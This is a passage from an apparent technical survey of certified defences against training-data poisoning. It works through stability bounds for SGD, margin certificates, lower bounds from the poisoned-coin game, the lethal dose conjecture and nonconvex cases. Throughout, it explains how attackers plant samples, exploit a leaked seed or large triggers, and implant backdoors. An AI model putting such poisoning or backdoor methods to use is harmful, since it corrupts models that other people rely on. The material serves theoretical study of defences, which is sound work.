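An attacker can also use the budget to destroy certificates. Each poisoned sample reduces the margin by at most 0.1, and therefore the number of poisoned samples the defender can certify against by at most one. A prediction with a clean score above 0.8 keeps a certificate against four samples after an attack with four samples. Balcan and colleagues point out a similar weakness in their own method, where an attacker cannot make a confident prediction wrong but may be able to make the learner less confident about a chosen input.

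The clean model is the one that the same training run would have produced from clean data, with the same seed, step size and number of passes. If the defender picks the step size by trying several values on the poisoned data, the clean data might have led to a different choice, and the drift bound doesn't cover the difference. Preprocessing can cause the same problem. For example, if the defender subtracts the dataset's mean from every input, one planted sample changes the mean and so changes all n samples. Rescaling each input to length 1 is safe because it treats every sample separately. The defender has to fix such choices in advance or base them on trusted data.

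### Why a small change in loss can still change the label

Uniform stability limits the change in loss, but a small change in loss can still flip a prediction. The losses used to train classifiers vary smoothly with the score, while the predicted label changes abruptly when the score crosses zero. For example, if an input's correct label is 1 and an attack lowers its score from 0.01 to −0.01, the prediction becomes wrong even though the logistic loss rises only from 0.688 to 0.698.

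Using the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, does not solve the problem. Under this loss, every deterministic learner whose predictions depend on its training data has a uniform stability of 1, the worst possible value. This includes SGD with a fixed seed. If such a learner labels an email as spam after training on one dataset and as harmless after training on another of the same size, then replacing the samples one by one to turn the first dataset into the second must change the label at some step. That single replacement changes the loss on the email by 1.

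Therefore, no useful learner can guarantee unchanged labels for all datasets and all inputs. Bousquet and Elisseeff applied their theory to classifiers that threshold a real-valued score, and measured the stability of the score rather than the label. The margin certificate also uses the score, and it does not cover inputs whose scores are too close to zero.

A limit on the change in loss can still protect a label if the loss is far enough from its value at the decision boundary, which is ln 2, or 0.693, for logistic regression. This guarantee is weaker because the conversion from drift to loss uses L, and the logistic loss changes more slowly than L allows at scores near zero. At a score of 0.5, for example, the loss for the predicted label is 0.474, which is 0.219 below the boundary value. With L = 1, the drift limit allows each poisoned sample to change the loss by up to 0.1, so the loss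 limit certifies the label against only two poisoned samples instead of four.

### Four guarantees

A stability result may bound the average change in loss, the parameter drift in most runs, the parameter drift in every run, or changes in the predicted label. The table shows what each bound means in the logistic regression example when the attacker plants four samples.

| Guarantee | In the example | If the attacker knows the target | If the attacker knows the seed |
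|---|---|---|---|
| Small expected change in loss | At most 0.4, averaged over seeds | Holds | Can fail |
| Small drift with high probability | Below 0.5 in about 84% of runs, sampling with replacement | Holds | Can fail |
| Small drift for every seed | At most 0.4, with shuffling | Holds | Holds |
| Unchanged label | For inputs of length 1 with a margin above 0.4, with shuffling | Holds | Holds |

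Uniform stability averages the loss over seeds, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a learner might toss a fair coin to decide whether to output a good classifier or the same classifier with all its labels reversed. If an attack swaps the two outcomes, the average loss on every input stays the same, but every predicted label changes for every seed. The proofs for SGD rule this out because they limit the average distance between the two runs, and distances cannot cancel.

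A limit on the average drift restricts how often large drifts occur. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches a positive value a with probability at most its average divided by a. When SGD samples with replacement, one poisoned sample causes an average drift of at most 0.1, so the drift reaches 0.5 in at most 20% of runs. With four poisoned samples, the bound on this probability is 80%, which is little protection. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 1% would require a margin 100 times the limit on average drift, or 10 for each poisoned sample.

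Markov's inequality is pessimistic because it uses only the average. In this example, each step on a poisoned sample adds at most 0.02 to the drift, so it takes at least 25 such steps to reach 0.5. SGD picks any one sample 5 times on average in 50,000 steps, and the chance of picking it at least 25 times is less than one in a billion. That chance rises to about 1 in 20,000 with two poisoned samples, 1% with three and 16% with four. It keeps rising quickly with more, since SGD picks five poisoned samples a total of 25 times on average.

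A failure probability of 1% here refers to 1% of training runs, not 1% of predictions. All of a model's predictions share the same drift, so many certificates may fail together in an unlucky run. Someone who trains a single model and uses it for a year depends on the drift from that one run the whole time.

Shuffling with a constant step size removes this uncertainty. But a small drift can still change a label, since an input with a score of 0.05 might get a different label after a single poisoned sample. Multiplying w by 10, on the other hand, moves the parameters a long way without changing any label.

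### Attackers who know the target or the seed

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a wrong prediction on a particular input. All the limits above still hold if the attacker knows that input, because the definition that Hardt and colleagues use covers the worst test point, and the drift limit does not depend on the test input. An attacker may choose a different set of four samples for each target email, but no such set can move the parameters by more than 0.4.

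The bound also covers indiscriminate attacks, which try to raise the overall error. The poisoned and clean models can disagree only on inputs without a certificate. If 3% of the test inputs have margins of 0.4 or less, four poisoned samples can change the test error by at most 3 percentage points. The true effect is probably smaller, since the attacker has to move all these scores with a single change in the parameters.

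An attacker who knows the seed is more dangerous when SGD samples with replacement. By replacing the two samples that SGD will pick most often, about 15 times each, the attacker raises the drift limit to about 0.6, which no longer protects a prediction with a score of 0.5. With shuffling, the guarantee still holds if the attacker knows the order, but not if the attacker can change it, because the argument compares two runs with the same order.

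In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) compare a secret seed (private randomness) with a seed that the attacker sees before choosing the replacements (public randomness). They prove that for any learner with a given error when the seed is secret, there is another learner whose error is no higher even when the attacker sees its seed.

The counterpart works because, if the original learner is more likely to get x wrong after training on dataset A than on dataset B, every seed that makes the counterpart get x wrong on B also makes it get x wrong on A. One way to achieve this is to draw a number u between 0 and 1 in advance and predict the label 1 whenever the original learner would predict 1 with a probability above u. For every u, the attacker's best dataset is the one that makes the correct label least likely, so knowing u doesn't help the attacker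 choose it.

The theorem gives no guarantee for a run of SGD whose seed has leaked. To apply this construction to SGD, the defender would need the probability of each label over all seeds, and estimating it in practice means training many models on the same data. Shuffling requires much less computation where its guarantee is strong enough.

### Correctness, triggers and unbounded inputs

A label that poisoning leaves unchanged may still be wrong. Balcan and colleagues point out that if a classifier labels everything as negative, whatever its training data, every prediction is certified against any number of poisoned samples. The margin certificate has the same limitation, since it shows only that the clean model would have predicted the same label.

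Balcan and colleagues instead certify that a prediction is correct, under the strong assumption that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class, such as linear classifiers, and makes no errors on clean data. If an attacker corrupts at most a fraction η of the samples, the true rule disagrees with at most a fraction η of the corrupted training set. The learner therefore considers every rule in the class with an error of at most η on that set. If these rules all give x the same label, the label must be correct, because the true rule is among them. If they disagree, the learner cannot certify any label for x at that level of corruption. When no rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the guarantee is weaker, and the learner can be wrong where every low-error rule in the class is also wrong.

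The margin certificate also gives little protection against large triggers. If an input has length 1 and a score of 0.5, adding a trigger of length 30 in a feature that the clean model ignores leaves the clean score at 0.5. But the input is now about 30 times as long, so one poisoned sample could shift its score by up to 3.

Rescaling the triggered input to length 1 doesn't help, because its score shrinks to about 0.017, below the 0.1 limit on the shift. In this example, a single planted sample is enough to make the score negative. Suppose the sample is almost entirely trigger and has the label −1, the clean samples don't use the trigger's feature, and the parameters start at zero. The planted sample's gradient then has a length of about 0.5, and five passes lower the score on the rescaled input by about 0.025. The defence would have to limit the size of the trigger relative to the rest of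 the input, for example by capping each feature before rescaling.

The certificate also relies on the system rescaling the attacker's training inputs. If the system accepted a planted input of length 1,000 without rescaling it, the drift limit for that sample would be 100 instead of 0.1, too large to certify any prediction with a realistic margin. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* calls a defender who trains naively on clean and poisoned data together "doomed".

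### A stable support vector machine

Vijitbenjaronk's 2020 Illinois thesis applies stability to targeted poisoning, in which an attacker tries to change the predictions on a few chosen examples without raising suspicion. The thesis proposes an algorithm meant to resist popular classes of attack, and its listed subjects include a stable support vector machine. The experiments use two binary tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s in the MNIST image collection and detecting spam in the TREC 2007 email collection. Vijitbenjaronk reports that the results agree with the theory.

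Support vector machines suit this purpose well, even though the kink in their loss can make SGD unstable. With an L2 penalty and training to the exact minimum, the result doesn't depend on the algorithm's path, so there is no random seed for an attacker to learn. Then k poisoned samples move the minimiser by at most 2Lk/(γn). The proof for smooth losses also covers the hinge loss if the gradient at the kink can be any slope between those on either side. With n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and inputs of length 1, the bound is 0.02 per poisoned sample. The hinge loss becomes zero once a training sample has a score of 1 on the correct side, and 49 poisoned samples, or about 0.5% of the training set, cannot flip a prediction with that score.

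Real solvers stop slightly short of the minimum, so the certificate has to account for the gap. A model whose penalised training loss is within e of its minimum lies within √(2e/γ) of the minimiser. If e is one millionth, this bound is about 0.014 for each of the two models, so the defender has to subtract 0.028 from the margin. A prediction with a score of 1 is then certified against 48 poisoned samples instead of 49.

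Experiments such as those in the thesis can show how close known attacks come to an upper bound of this kind. They can't confirm the bound, because a failed attack is consistent with any upper bound. A large gap between known attacks and the bound could mean either that the bound is loose or that nobody has yet found the best attack.

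## How hard to poison can an accurate learner be?

No attacker can poison a learner that ignores its training data, but such a learner is useless. An accurate learner has to respond to its data, so an attacker has some influence whatever algorithm the defender chooses. Learning theorists have worked out how much damage is unavoidable, and no stability analysis can prove a bound below that amount.

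### Prediction stability

These results use a notion of stability that concerns predicted labels. Hanneke and colleagues define the prediction stability of a deterministic learner A as

λ = Pr[ A(S′)(x) ≠ A(S)(x) for some S′ that differs from S in at most ηn samples ]

where S is a random clean training set of size n and x is a random test input. The attacker sees both before choosing which samples to replace, and may replace a fraction η of them, so the poisoning budget is k = ηn. As with uniform stability, a smaller number means a more stable learner.

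The attacker knows the test point under both definitions, but uniform stability covers every dataset and test point, while prediction stability averages over random ones. This averaging makes it possible to work with labels directly. Under the zero-one loss, a deterministic learner has the worst possible uniform stability if replacing one training example can change even one predicted label, but prediction stability weights such cases by how often they occur. For a linear model, λ is at most the average share of test inputs without a margin certificate.

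Let ε be the learner's error on clean data, and let the poisoned error be the chance that the attacker can make it mislabel a random test point. Hanneke and colleagues note that

max(ε, λ) ≤ poisoned error ≤ ε + λ

The upper limit holds because a label that is wrong after poisoning was either wrong already or changed by the attack. The lower limit holds because the attacker can achieve ε by doing nothing, and wherever the attacker can change the label, at least one of the two labels is wrong and the attacker can choose it, so the error is also at least λ. A learner with a clean error of 5% and a λ of 3% therefore has a poisoned error between 5% and 8%. The poisoned error allows a separate attack for each test point, so a single poisoned model may do much less damage.

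### The poisoned coin

Suppose many people receive the same newsletter, and some report it as spam while others don't. A filter must predict whether the next recipient will report it. Since the input is always the same, this is equivalent to predicting a coin toss from n earlier tosses of the same coin, with an unknown probability p of heads. The attacker sees all the tosses, including the one the learner must predict, and may change a fraction η of the earlier ones. Hanneke and colleagues introduced this game, and Chornomaz and colleagues used it to show that any learner's error can exceed the lowest possible error by an amount of order √η.

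Someone who knows p does best to predict the more likely side, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). A learner's excess error is its probability of being wrong minus this minimum. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner answers "heads" after n clean tosses.

When η = 1%, √η = 0.1, and we can consider coins with p between 0.4 and 0.6. At p = 0.6, "heads" is wrong 40% of the time and "tails" 60%, so always answering "tails" would have an excess error of 0.2. A learner with an excess error of at most 0.05 on clean data can therefore answer "tails" at most a quarter of the time, so F(0.6) is at least 0.75. By the same reasoning, F(0.4) is at most 0.25. If we divide the range from 0.4 to 0.6 into ten intervals of width 0.02, F must rise by at least 0.05 in one of them.

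The attacker acts when p is at the midpoint of that interval. By changing about 1% of the tosses, the attacker can make them look exactly like tosses of a coin with p higher or lower by 0.01. For example, turning each tail of a fair coin into a head with probability 0.02 makes p look like 0.51. The attacker shifts the apparent p down if the next toss is heads and up if it is tails. The resulting excess error is at least half the rise in F, or about 0.025.

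A learner that switches its answer more gradually as p crosses one half gives the attacker less influence, but it makes more mistakes on clean data. An accurate learner has to switch within a range of width about √η. That range contains only about 1/√η steps of size η, so at least one step must change the answer with probability of order √η. Regularising SGD does not avoid this limit, because it reduces the drift but does not create a margin when the tosses are almost evenly split.

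### Why deterministic learners fail

The obvious deterministic strategy is to answer with the majority. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, and an attacker who changes 1% of the tosses can move it by 100. The attacker can then force a wrong answer about 98% of the time, whereas guessing is wrong only 50% of the time. With a million tosses, the attacker can move the count by 20 standard deviations and almost always succeeds. More data makes the majority vote easier to attack because the number of tosses the attacker can change grows in proportion to the total number n, while random fluctuations grow only with √n.

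Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has a similar weak point. The learner must answer "heads" if all the tosses are heads and "tails" if all are tails, or it would always be wrong about a coin that always lands that way, even without an attack. The probability F(p) that it answers "heads" when the coin lands heads with probability p is a polynomial in p, so it goes continuously from 0 to 1 and equals one half for some p. For that coin, the learner gives each answer half the time. An inequality of Michel Talagrand's shows that, for almost every sequence of n tosses, changing a few multiples of √n tosses is enough to switch the answer. With 10,000 tosses, 315 changes are enough to dictate the answer with probability at least 99.99%. The learner is then almost always wrong, even though always answering with the likelier side would be wrong at most half the time.

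### What randomness repairs

Chornomaz and colleagues describe a randomised strategy for the coin, in which the learner picks about 1/η tosses at random and answers with their majority. For η = 1%, the learner might pick 101 tosses, of which about one is poisoned. One changed toss can alter the majority only if the others are almost evenly split. If half of the 10,000 tosses are heads and the attacker turns 100 tails into heads, the learner answers "heads" 58% of the time instead of 50%. The excess error is 0.08 for a fair coin and at most about 0.09 for any other. The unavoidable excess error from 1% poisoning in this game therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.09.

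This strategy fails if the attacker sees which 101 tosses the learner will use, because the attacker can then make all its changes to those tosses. Chornomaz and colleagues use a construction against leaked seeds that avoids this problem. Applied to this learner, it draws a random threshold, typically within 0.05 of one half, and answers "heads" if the share of heads in the whole training set exceeds the threshold. An attacker who sees the threshold can control the answer only if the threshold is within 0.01 of the clean share of heads. For a fair coin, this happens about 16% of the time. In the other 84% of cases, the attacker cannot change the answer, which is wrong half the time, so the total error is again 58%.

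Once the threshold is public, the learner is deterministic and has a weak point like any other deterministic learner. The attack works only if the coin's p matches that weak point, and it usually doesn't, because p is fixed before the learner draws the threshold.

### From one coin to a class of rules

The general results compare the learner with the best rule in a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers. The bounds depend on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane, d is 3, because lines can split three points that form a triangle in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen.

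With d different coins, each accounts for about n/d of the tosses. An attacker who knows which coin the learner has to predict can make all the changes to that coin, altering a fraction dη of its tosses. The harm therefore rises from order √η to order √(dη). For η = 1% and d = 10, √(dη) is about 0.32. In the proof, each coin's p is drawn at random, so tosses of the other coins give no information about the target.

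Poisoning does less harm if some rule in the class labels all clean data correctly. Clean copies of the same input then always have the same label, so the learner can still recover that label if the attacker changes only a few of them. The attacker can still cause errors on rare inputs. In the construction of Hanneke and colleagues, d − 1 inputs each appear with probability η/2, so the attacker can often relabel every copy of the target input in the training set. The learner then cannot tell which label is correct and is wrong about half the time. These rare inputs make up a share of order dη of the test points, so the error is also of order dη, which is the optimal rate.

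| | Some rule in the class is perfect | No rule needs to be perfect |
|---|---|---|
| What the rate measures | Poisoned error | Excess over the best rule in the class |
| Optimal rate | dη | √(dη), up to a logarithmic factor |
| Proven lower limit | The smaller of dη/32 and 1/100, if n ≥ 1/η | √(dη)/36, if η < 1/d and n ≥ (6/η) ln(64/√(dη)) |
| Proven upper limit | 42dη, if n ≥ 1/η | 36√(dη) ln(e/(dη)), if η < 1/(4d) and n ≥ 1/η |
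| Learner that achieves it | Can be deterministic | Must be randomised |

The lower limits apply to the hardest data distribution, not to every dataset. The lower limit for perfect rules also requires the class to contain two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another. The lower and upper limits have very different constants. For a perfect rule with η = 0.1% and d = 10, the lower limit is 0.0003 and the upper limit is 0.42. Without a perfect rule, the upper limit at η = 1% and d = 1 is about 20, which is vacuous. The rates show how the harm from poisoning grows with d and η, but give little idea of its size in a particular system.

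More data doesn't reduce the excess error from poisoning if the attacker controls a fixed fraction η of the data. Chornomaz and colleagues find that for every learner there is a single distribution on which the excess error is of order √(dη) for infinitely many sample sizes. If the number of poisoned samples is fixed instead, η shrinks as the sample size n grows. For one coin, 100 poisoned tosses among 10,000 give √η = 0.1, and 100 among a million give 0.01.

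### The learners that reach these rates

The lower limits apply to all learners, including SGD. SGD is not among the learners known to match them, and neither Hanneke and colleagues nor Chornomaz and colleagues show that it could.

When a perfect rule exists, Hanneke and colleagues split the training set into about 7ηn parts, train a model on each part and combine the models' predictions by vote. With n = 10,000 and η = 1%, there are 700 models, each trained on about 14 samples. An attacker who replaces 100 samples can affect at most 100 of the models. Smaller parts would make the vote harder to overturn but each model less accurate.

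When there may be no perfect rule, Chornomaz and colleagues use a method from differential privacy to choose a rule at random, favouring those with low training error. In a class of M rules, they pick each rule with probability proportional to exp(−t × training error), where t = √(ln M/η). Replacing a fraction η of the samples changes each rule's training error by at most η, which changes the probability of any predicted label by at most 4tη, or 4√(η ln M). The random choice raises the expected training error by at most (ln M)/t, or √(η ln M). For an infinite class such as linear classifiers, the learner first uses a small random subsample to pick a finite set of representative rules.

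SGD's randomness gives it some protection in the coin game. Suppose logistic regression has a single input, always equal to 1, and trains on 10,000 fair tosses with a step size of 0.01 and five shuffled passes. Each toss's influence fades to about 37% of its initial value after 400 further steps, so the final model depends mostly on the last several hundred tosses, much like a vote over a random subsample. If an attacker who doesn't know the order changes 1% of the tosses, the model gives the wrong answer about 71% of the time, compared with 58% for a vote over 101 random tosses and 98% for a majority vote over all of them. Averaging the parameters over the whole run would roughly halve the bound on expected drift but raise the poisoned error to about 98%, because the averaged model hardly depends on the order and almost always agrees with the majority.

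### The lethal dose conjecture

The VC dimension describes a whole class of rules, but some inputs are easier to learn than others. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if even the most data-efficient learner needs m clean samples to label an input reliably, then no learner with n training samples can withstand more than order n/m poisoned ones. For m = 100 and n = 10,000, the limit would be of order 100 poisoned samples. A random draw of 100 training samples would then contain one poisoned sample on average.

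The conjecture covers only learners that take their labels from the data. If someone swapped the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set, the learner's predictions would have to swap too. Without this condition, a learner that always answers "cat" would be a trivial counterexample.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for two simple tasks. In bijection uncovering, the learner can already tell k groups of inputs apart and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. In instance memorization, the inputs have unrelated labels that the learner must memorize one by one. With 1,000 equally common inputs, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 samples to see a particular input once. That input also makes up about 1/1,000 of the training set, so an attacker who can corrupt roughly that share of the set can relabel every copy.

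They also present a proof for classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds. However, *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists only the two simpler tasks as rigorously proven. It also argues that the conjecture may overestimate how much an attack can reduce overall accuracy, because different test points may require different poisoned samples.

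Noisy labels appear to be a problem for the conjecture even in targeted attacks. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, it takes about 4,100 tosses to identify the likelier side with 90% confidence. Under the conjecture, the lethal dose would be on the order of 1/4,100 of the data, or 0.024%. But to overturn the majority in a large training set, an attacker has to change about 1% of the tosses, which is about 40 times that dose. For a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time, the ratio is about 400, so no single constant makes the conjecture hold for all coins.

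## What bound remains when the loss is not convex?

The limits on poisoning for convex losses depend on clean samples never pushing two runs of SGD further apart. Neural networks have nonconvex losses, so clean samples can push the runs further apart. Hardt and colleagues prove a bound for these losses too, but it requires step sizes that shrink quickly, and it limits only the change in loss averaged over the random order of the samples.

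### How clean samples amplify the drift

Consider the loss −βw²/2, a hill with its top at w = 0. Its gradient is −βw, so an SGD update multiplies w by 1 + αβ. Two runs on opposite sides of the top roll down in opposite directions, and each step increases the distance between them by the same factor. No β-smooth loss can do worse, because

‖G(u) − G(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ + α‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ (1 + αβ)‖u − v‖

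With a constant step size, the product of these factors grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the logistic regression example, αβ was 0.0025 and training took 50,000 steps. For a nonconvex loss with the same constants, this inequality would allow steps on clean samples to multiply an early difference by 1.0025^50,000, or about 10^54.

Hardt and colleagues therefore assume step sizes of at most c/t. Write q for βc. A difference that arises at step t then grows by step T by a factor of at most

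(1 + q/(t+1)) × … × (1 + q/T) ≤ exp(q/(t+1) + … + q/T) ≤ (T/t)^q

The first inequality holds because 1 + x ≤ e^x, and the second because 1/(t+1) + … + 1/T is at most ln(T/t). The growth is now a power of T instead of an exponential.

### Waiting for the planted sample

This is still not enough for a useful bound. Suppose n = 50,000, training makes 50 passes (T = 2.5 million), β = 100, L = 1 and c = 0.01, so that q = 1. If SGD picks the planted sample at the first step, the two runs move up to 0.02 apart, and the later steps could stretch that gap to 25,000. The chance of picking it first is only 1 in 50,000, but this case still adds 0.5 to the bound on the average drift. Picks at all later steps add another 0.5, for a total of 1, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

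Half of that total comes from a rare event in which the proof allows a drift of 25,000, although the loss cannot change by more than 1. Hardt and colleagues remove this waste by treating early picks separately. They choose a step t0 and distinguish two cases:

- SGD picks the planted sample by step t0. The probability is at most t0/n, and the loss changes by at most 1.
- SGD does not pick it by step t0. The runs are still identical at that point, and any later difference starts from a smaller step and has less time to grow.

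In the second case, each step t after t0 has a probability of 1/n of picking the planted sample. A pick adds at most 2cL/t to the drift, which then grows by a factor of at most (T/t)^q. Adding up these contributions gives

(2cL/n) Σ (1/t)(T/t)^q ≤ (2L/(βn)) (T/t0)^q

where the sum runs over the steps after t0. Multiplying by L turns drift into loss, so the expected change in loss on any test point is at most

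t0/n + (2L²/(βn)) (T/t0)^q

A larger t0 raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to t0 to zero gives

t0 = (2cL²)^(1/(q+1)) T^(q/(q+1))

At this value the second term is 1/q times the first, and the bound becomes

(1 + 1/q) (2cL²)^(1/(q+1)) T^(q/(q+1)) / n

Hardt and colleagues have n − 1 in place of n, which hardly matters.

The exponent of T is q/(q + 1), where q = βc. It lies between 0 and 1, so the bound grows more slowly than the number of steps. The bound grows as √T when q = 1 and as T^0.91 when q = 10. The exponent also determines how much adding clean data helps. With a fixed number of passes, T grows in proportion to n, and the bound shrinks as n^(−1/(q+1)). Halving the bound takes four times as much data when q = 1 and 2,048 times as much when q = 10.

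### More than one planted sample

If the attacker replaces k samples, the probability that SGD picks one of them by step t0 is at most kt0/n, and the probability that it picks one at each later step is k/n. Both terms of the bound are therefore k times as large, so the best t0 stays the same and the whole bound is k times the bound for one sample.

### Two training runs

For c = 0.01, the best t0 is about 224, and the bound is about 0.009 per planted sample. The total bound reaches 1 at 112 planted samples, or 0.2% of the training set. This looks like a strong guarantee for a nonconvex loss and 50 passes over the data.

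However, the step sizes add up to only 0.153, and the first 1,200 steps, which use about 2% of the samples, account for half of that. With L = 1, training can move the parameters by at most 0.153 and reduce the loss on any sample by at most the same amount, so a model that starts with an average loss of 0.5 cannot get below about 0.35. Two runs from the same starting point also cannot end more than 0.306 apart, whatever data they use. This limit is lower than the theorem's for 35 or more planted samples.

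Combining the two arguments tightens the bound somewhat. Using 0.306 instead of 1 as the largest possible change in loss after an early pick lowers the bound to about 0.005 per sample, and it stays below the simple limit for up to 61 samples.

For c = 0.1, q is 10 and the formula for t0 gives about 566,000. This is far more than n, so the first term alone exceeds 1. A smaller t0 doesn't help, because at t0 = 50,000 the second term is about 4 × 10^10. The table below shows the transition between the two cases.

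| c | Most that one run can travel | Best t0 | Bound for one planted sample | Limit from distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.08 | 6 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 224 | 0.009 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 0.31 | 6,300 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 0.03 | 0.46 | 31,100 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 566,000 | 12 | 3.1 |

The bound for a single sample reaches 1 at c ≈ 0.032, where each run can move only about 0.5. At β = 100, the theorem is therefore informative only for runs that stay close to their starting point.

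Training for longer does not get around this, because the distance grows only with the logarithm of T. With c = 0.01 and L = 1, SGD would need about 10^43 steps to travel a distance of 1. Charles and Papailiopoulos make a similar objection to the theorem. They note that with such small steps, SGD may take exponentially many steps to get provably close to a point where the gradient is zero.

Regularisation helps only if it is very strong. Hardt and colleagues show that an L2 penalty with constant μ lowers the expansiveness from 1 + αβ to 1 + α(β − μ). With β = 100, the penalty of 0.01 from the logistic regression example would lower q from 1 to 0.9999. A penalty above 100 would make every step bring the runs closer together, but it would also make the loss convex.

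Reducing L lowers the bound less when q is large. The bound is proportional to L^(2/(q+1)), so halving L halves the bound for q = 1 but lowers it by only 12% for q = 10. Dropout, which randomly sets part of each gradient to zero, multiplies L by a factor below 1 in the analysis of Hardt and colleagues.

### What the average over orders hides

The convex bound with shuffling and a constant step size holds for every random seed, but the nonconvex theorem holds only on average over seeds. Its proof relies on SGD usually taking many steps before it first picks the changed sample. An attacker who knows the order can replace the sample that SGD picks first, and this argument then gives no protection.

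The theorem also doesn't limit the drift in runs with an early pick, so it can only limit how often a label changes, not certify the label in every run. Suppose a prediction's loss is 0.2 below its value at the decision boundary, and the attacker plants ten samples in the run with c = 0.01. The average change in loss is at most 0.09, so by Markov's inequality the loss can rise by 0.2 in at most 45% of training runs. The combined bound of 0.005 per sample lowers this limit to 25%.

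### Is the proof to blame?

A vacuous bound may mean that the proof is loose or the algorithm is unstable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, look for losses on which SGD is as unstable as possible. They use quadratic losses that curve downwards in one direction. The attacker replaces a sample that pushes the parameters one way along this direction with one that pushes them the other way, and SGD steps on the clean samples then amplify the difference.

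For step sizes of about a/(βt), with a below 0.1 and T > n, Zhang and colleagues prove that the uniform stability is at least T^a/(6n^(1+a)). This lower bound is weak, since with 50 passes and a = 0.1 it is about 1/(4n), which does not rule out very good protection. For constant step sizes, their lower bound is exp(aT/2)/n² for some positive constant a, and they conclude that improving on an exponential bound is "hopeless" without additional assumptions.

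However, their quadratic losses get steeper without limit, so they have no fixed L and are not confined between 0 and 1. The theorem of Hardt and colleagues requires both conditions. With a fixed L, the amplification eventually stops because the gradients of two runs can differ by at most 2L. Once the runs are more than 2L/β apart, a clean sample can add at most 2αL to the distance.

A modified hill satisfies all the conditions. Its slope increases with distance from the top until it reaches L, stays constant for a while, and then decreases as the hill flattens out. Suppose SGD starts at the top, where the clean samples have zero gradient. One sample in the training set pushes the parameters to the right, and the attacker swaps it for one that pushes them to the left. With either training set, SGD stays at the top until it picks this sample. The clean samples then carry the two runs down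 opposite sides of the hill.

With c = 0.01 and the other constants as before, the runs end at least 0.02 apart if SGD picks the sample in the first 1,580 steps, which happens about 3% of the time. If it picks the sample at the first step, they end 0.31 apart. Averaged over all orders, they end about 0.0025 apart, and the loss on a test point with a slope of 1 changes by the same amount. The theorem's limit of 0.009 is less than four times this average, and the combined limit of 0.005 is only twice the average.

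The hill also shows that the exponent of T is correct. If SGD picks the planted sample within the first T^(q/(q+1)) steps, up to a constant factor, the clean samples have time to carry the runs to the steep part. The probability of picking it that early is of order T^(q/(q+1))/n, which matches the upper bound's dependence on T and n.

Zhang and colleagues state a better upper bound, of order T^a/n^(1+a), but the hill is a counterexample when the number of passes is fixed and n is large. Their proof appears to go wrong by applying a bound on the drift in runs that have not drawn the planted sample by step t to runs that first draw it at step t.

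Constant steps are worse. With α = 0.001 on the same hill, a single pick moves each run 0.001 away from the top. The clean samples then increase this distance by 10% per step, so after about 25 steps both runs are on the steep part, and about 500 steps later they are 1 apart. One planted sample can therefore change a loss by its full range, from 0 to 1, however many clean samples there are. No proof that uses only L, β and the range of the loss can rule this out.

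The hill is an artificial example because SGD starts exactly at the top. If SGD started well to one side, a small push would leave both runs on that side.

### Two valleys

Park, Şimşekli and Erdogdu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers*, give an example that does not need a special starting point. The model is a single number w between 0 and 4, with a random starting value, and there are two types of sample:

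- Type 0 has a loss with two valleys, one at w = 1 and one at w = 3, separated by a ridge at w = 2.
- Type 1 has the loss (w − 1)², with a single valley at w = 1.

If all n training samples are of type 0, SGD ends in whichever valley it started in, so it ends at 1 half the time and at 3 half the time. The loss on a test point of type 1 is 0 if SGD ends at 1 and 4 if it ends at 3, so it averages 2. The attacker then replaces one sample with a sample of type 1. With a step size of 1/3, a single step on this sample moves the parameter from 3 to about 1.67, across the ridge, and steps on clean samples then bring it to 1. In a long enough run SGD is almost certain to pick the planted sample, so for every n the average loss falls from 2 to 0.

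Unlike with a strongly convex loss, the clean samples here cannot undo the effect of the planted step, because their loss is equally low at both minima. The loss has a kink at the peak between them, but smoothing it would not change the outcome, because the planted step lands well past it.

The large step matters much more, because the same loss can be vulnerable to one planted sample at one step size and not at another. Park and colleagues say the result holds for any step size between 0 and 1 if SGD runs long enough. But with a step size of 0.01, a parameter that has settled at 3 needs at least 35 steps on the planted sample in close succession to cross the ridge. With 50,000 samples this practically never happens, and if SGD shuffles the data, it can pick the same sample at most twice in a row. When steps are very small, SGD follows the average gradient, and the valley at 3 disappears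 only if the attacker controls a third of the data.

### Losses with many equally good minima

Some nonconvex losses have no poor valleys in which SGD can get stuck. Charles and Papailiopoulos study losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If F is the average training loss and F* is its lowest value, the condition requires

½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − F*)

for some positive constant μ. The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is lowest. Strongly convex losses satisfy the condition, but so do some nonconvex losses with many minimisers. It also implies that w is at most ‖∇F(w)‖/μ away from the nearest minimiser.

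This almost gives a bound on poisoning. By the same argument as for strongly convex losses, every minimiser of the poisoned loss is within 2Lk/(μn) of some minimiser of the clean loss.

But this may not be the minimiser that SGD would have found on clean data. Charles and Papailiopoulos prove uniform stability only by assuming that it is, and they call this assumption "extremely strict". Without it, they prove only a weaker kind of stability that averages over random training sets.

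A backdoor shows why the assumption matters. If no clean sample contains the trigger, the weight that the model gives to the trigger doesn't affect the clean loss. The poisoned model can therefore be an exact minimiser of the clean loss and still respond to the trigger as the attacker wants.

### Averaging over the data

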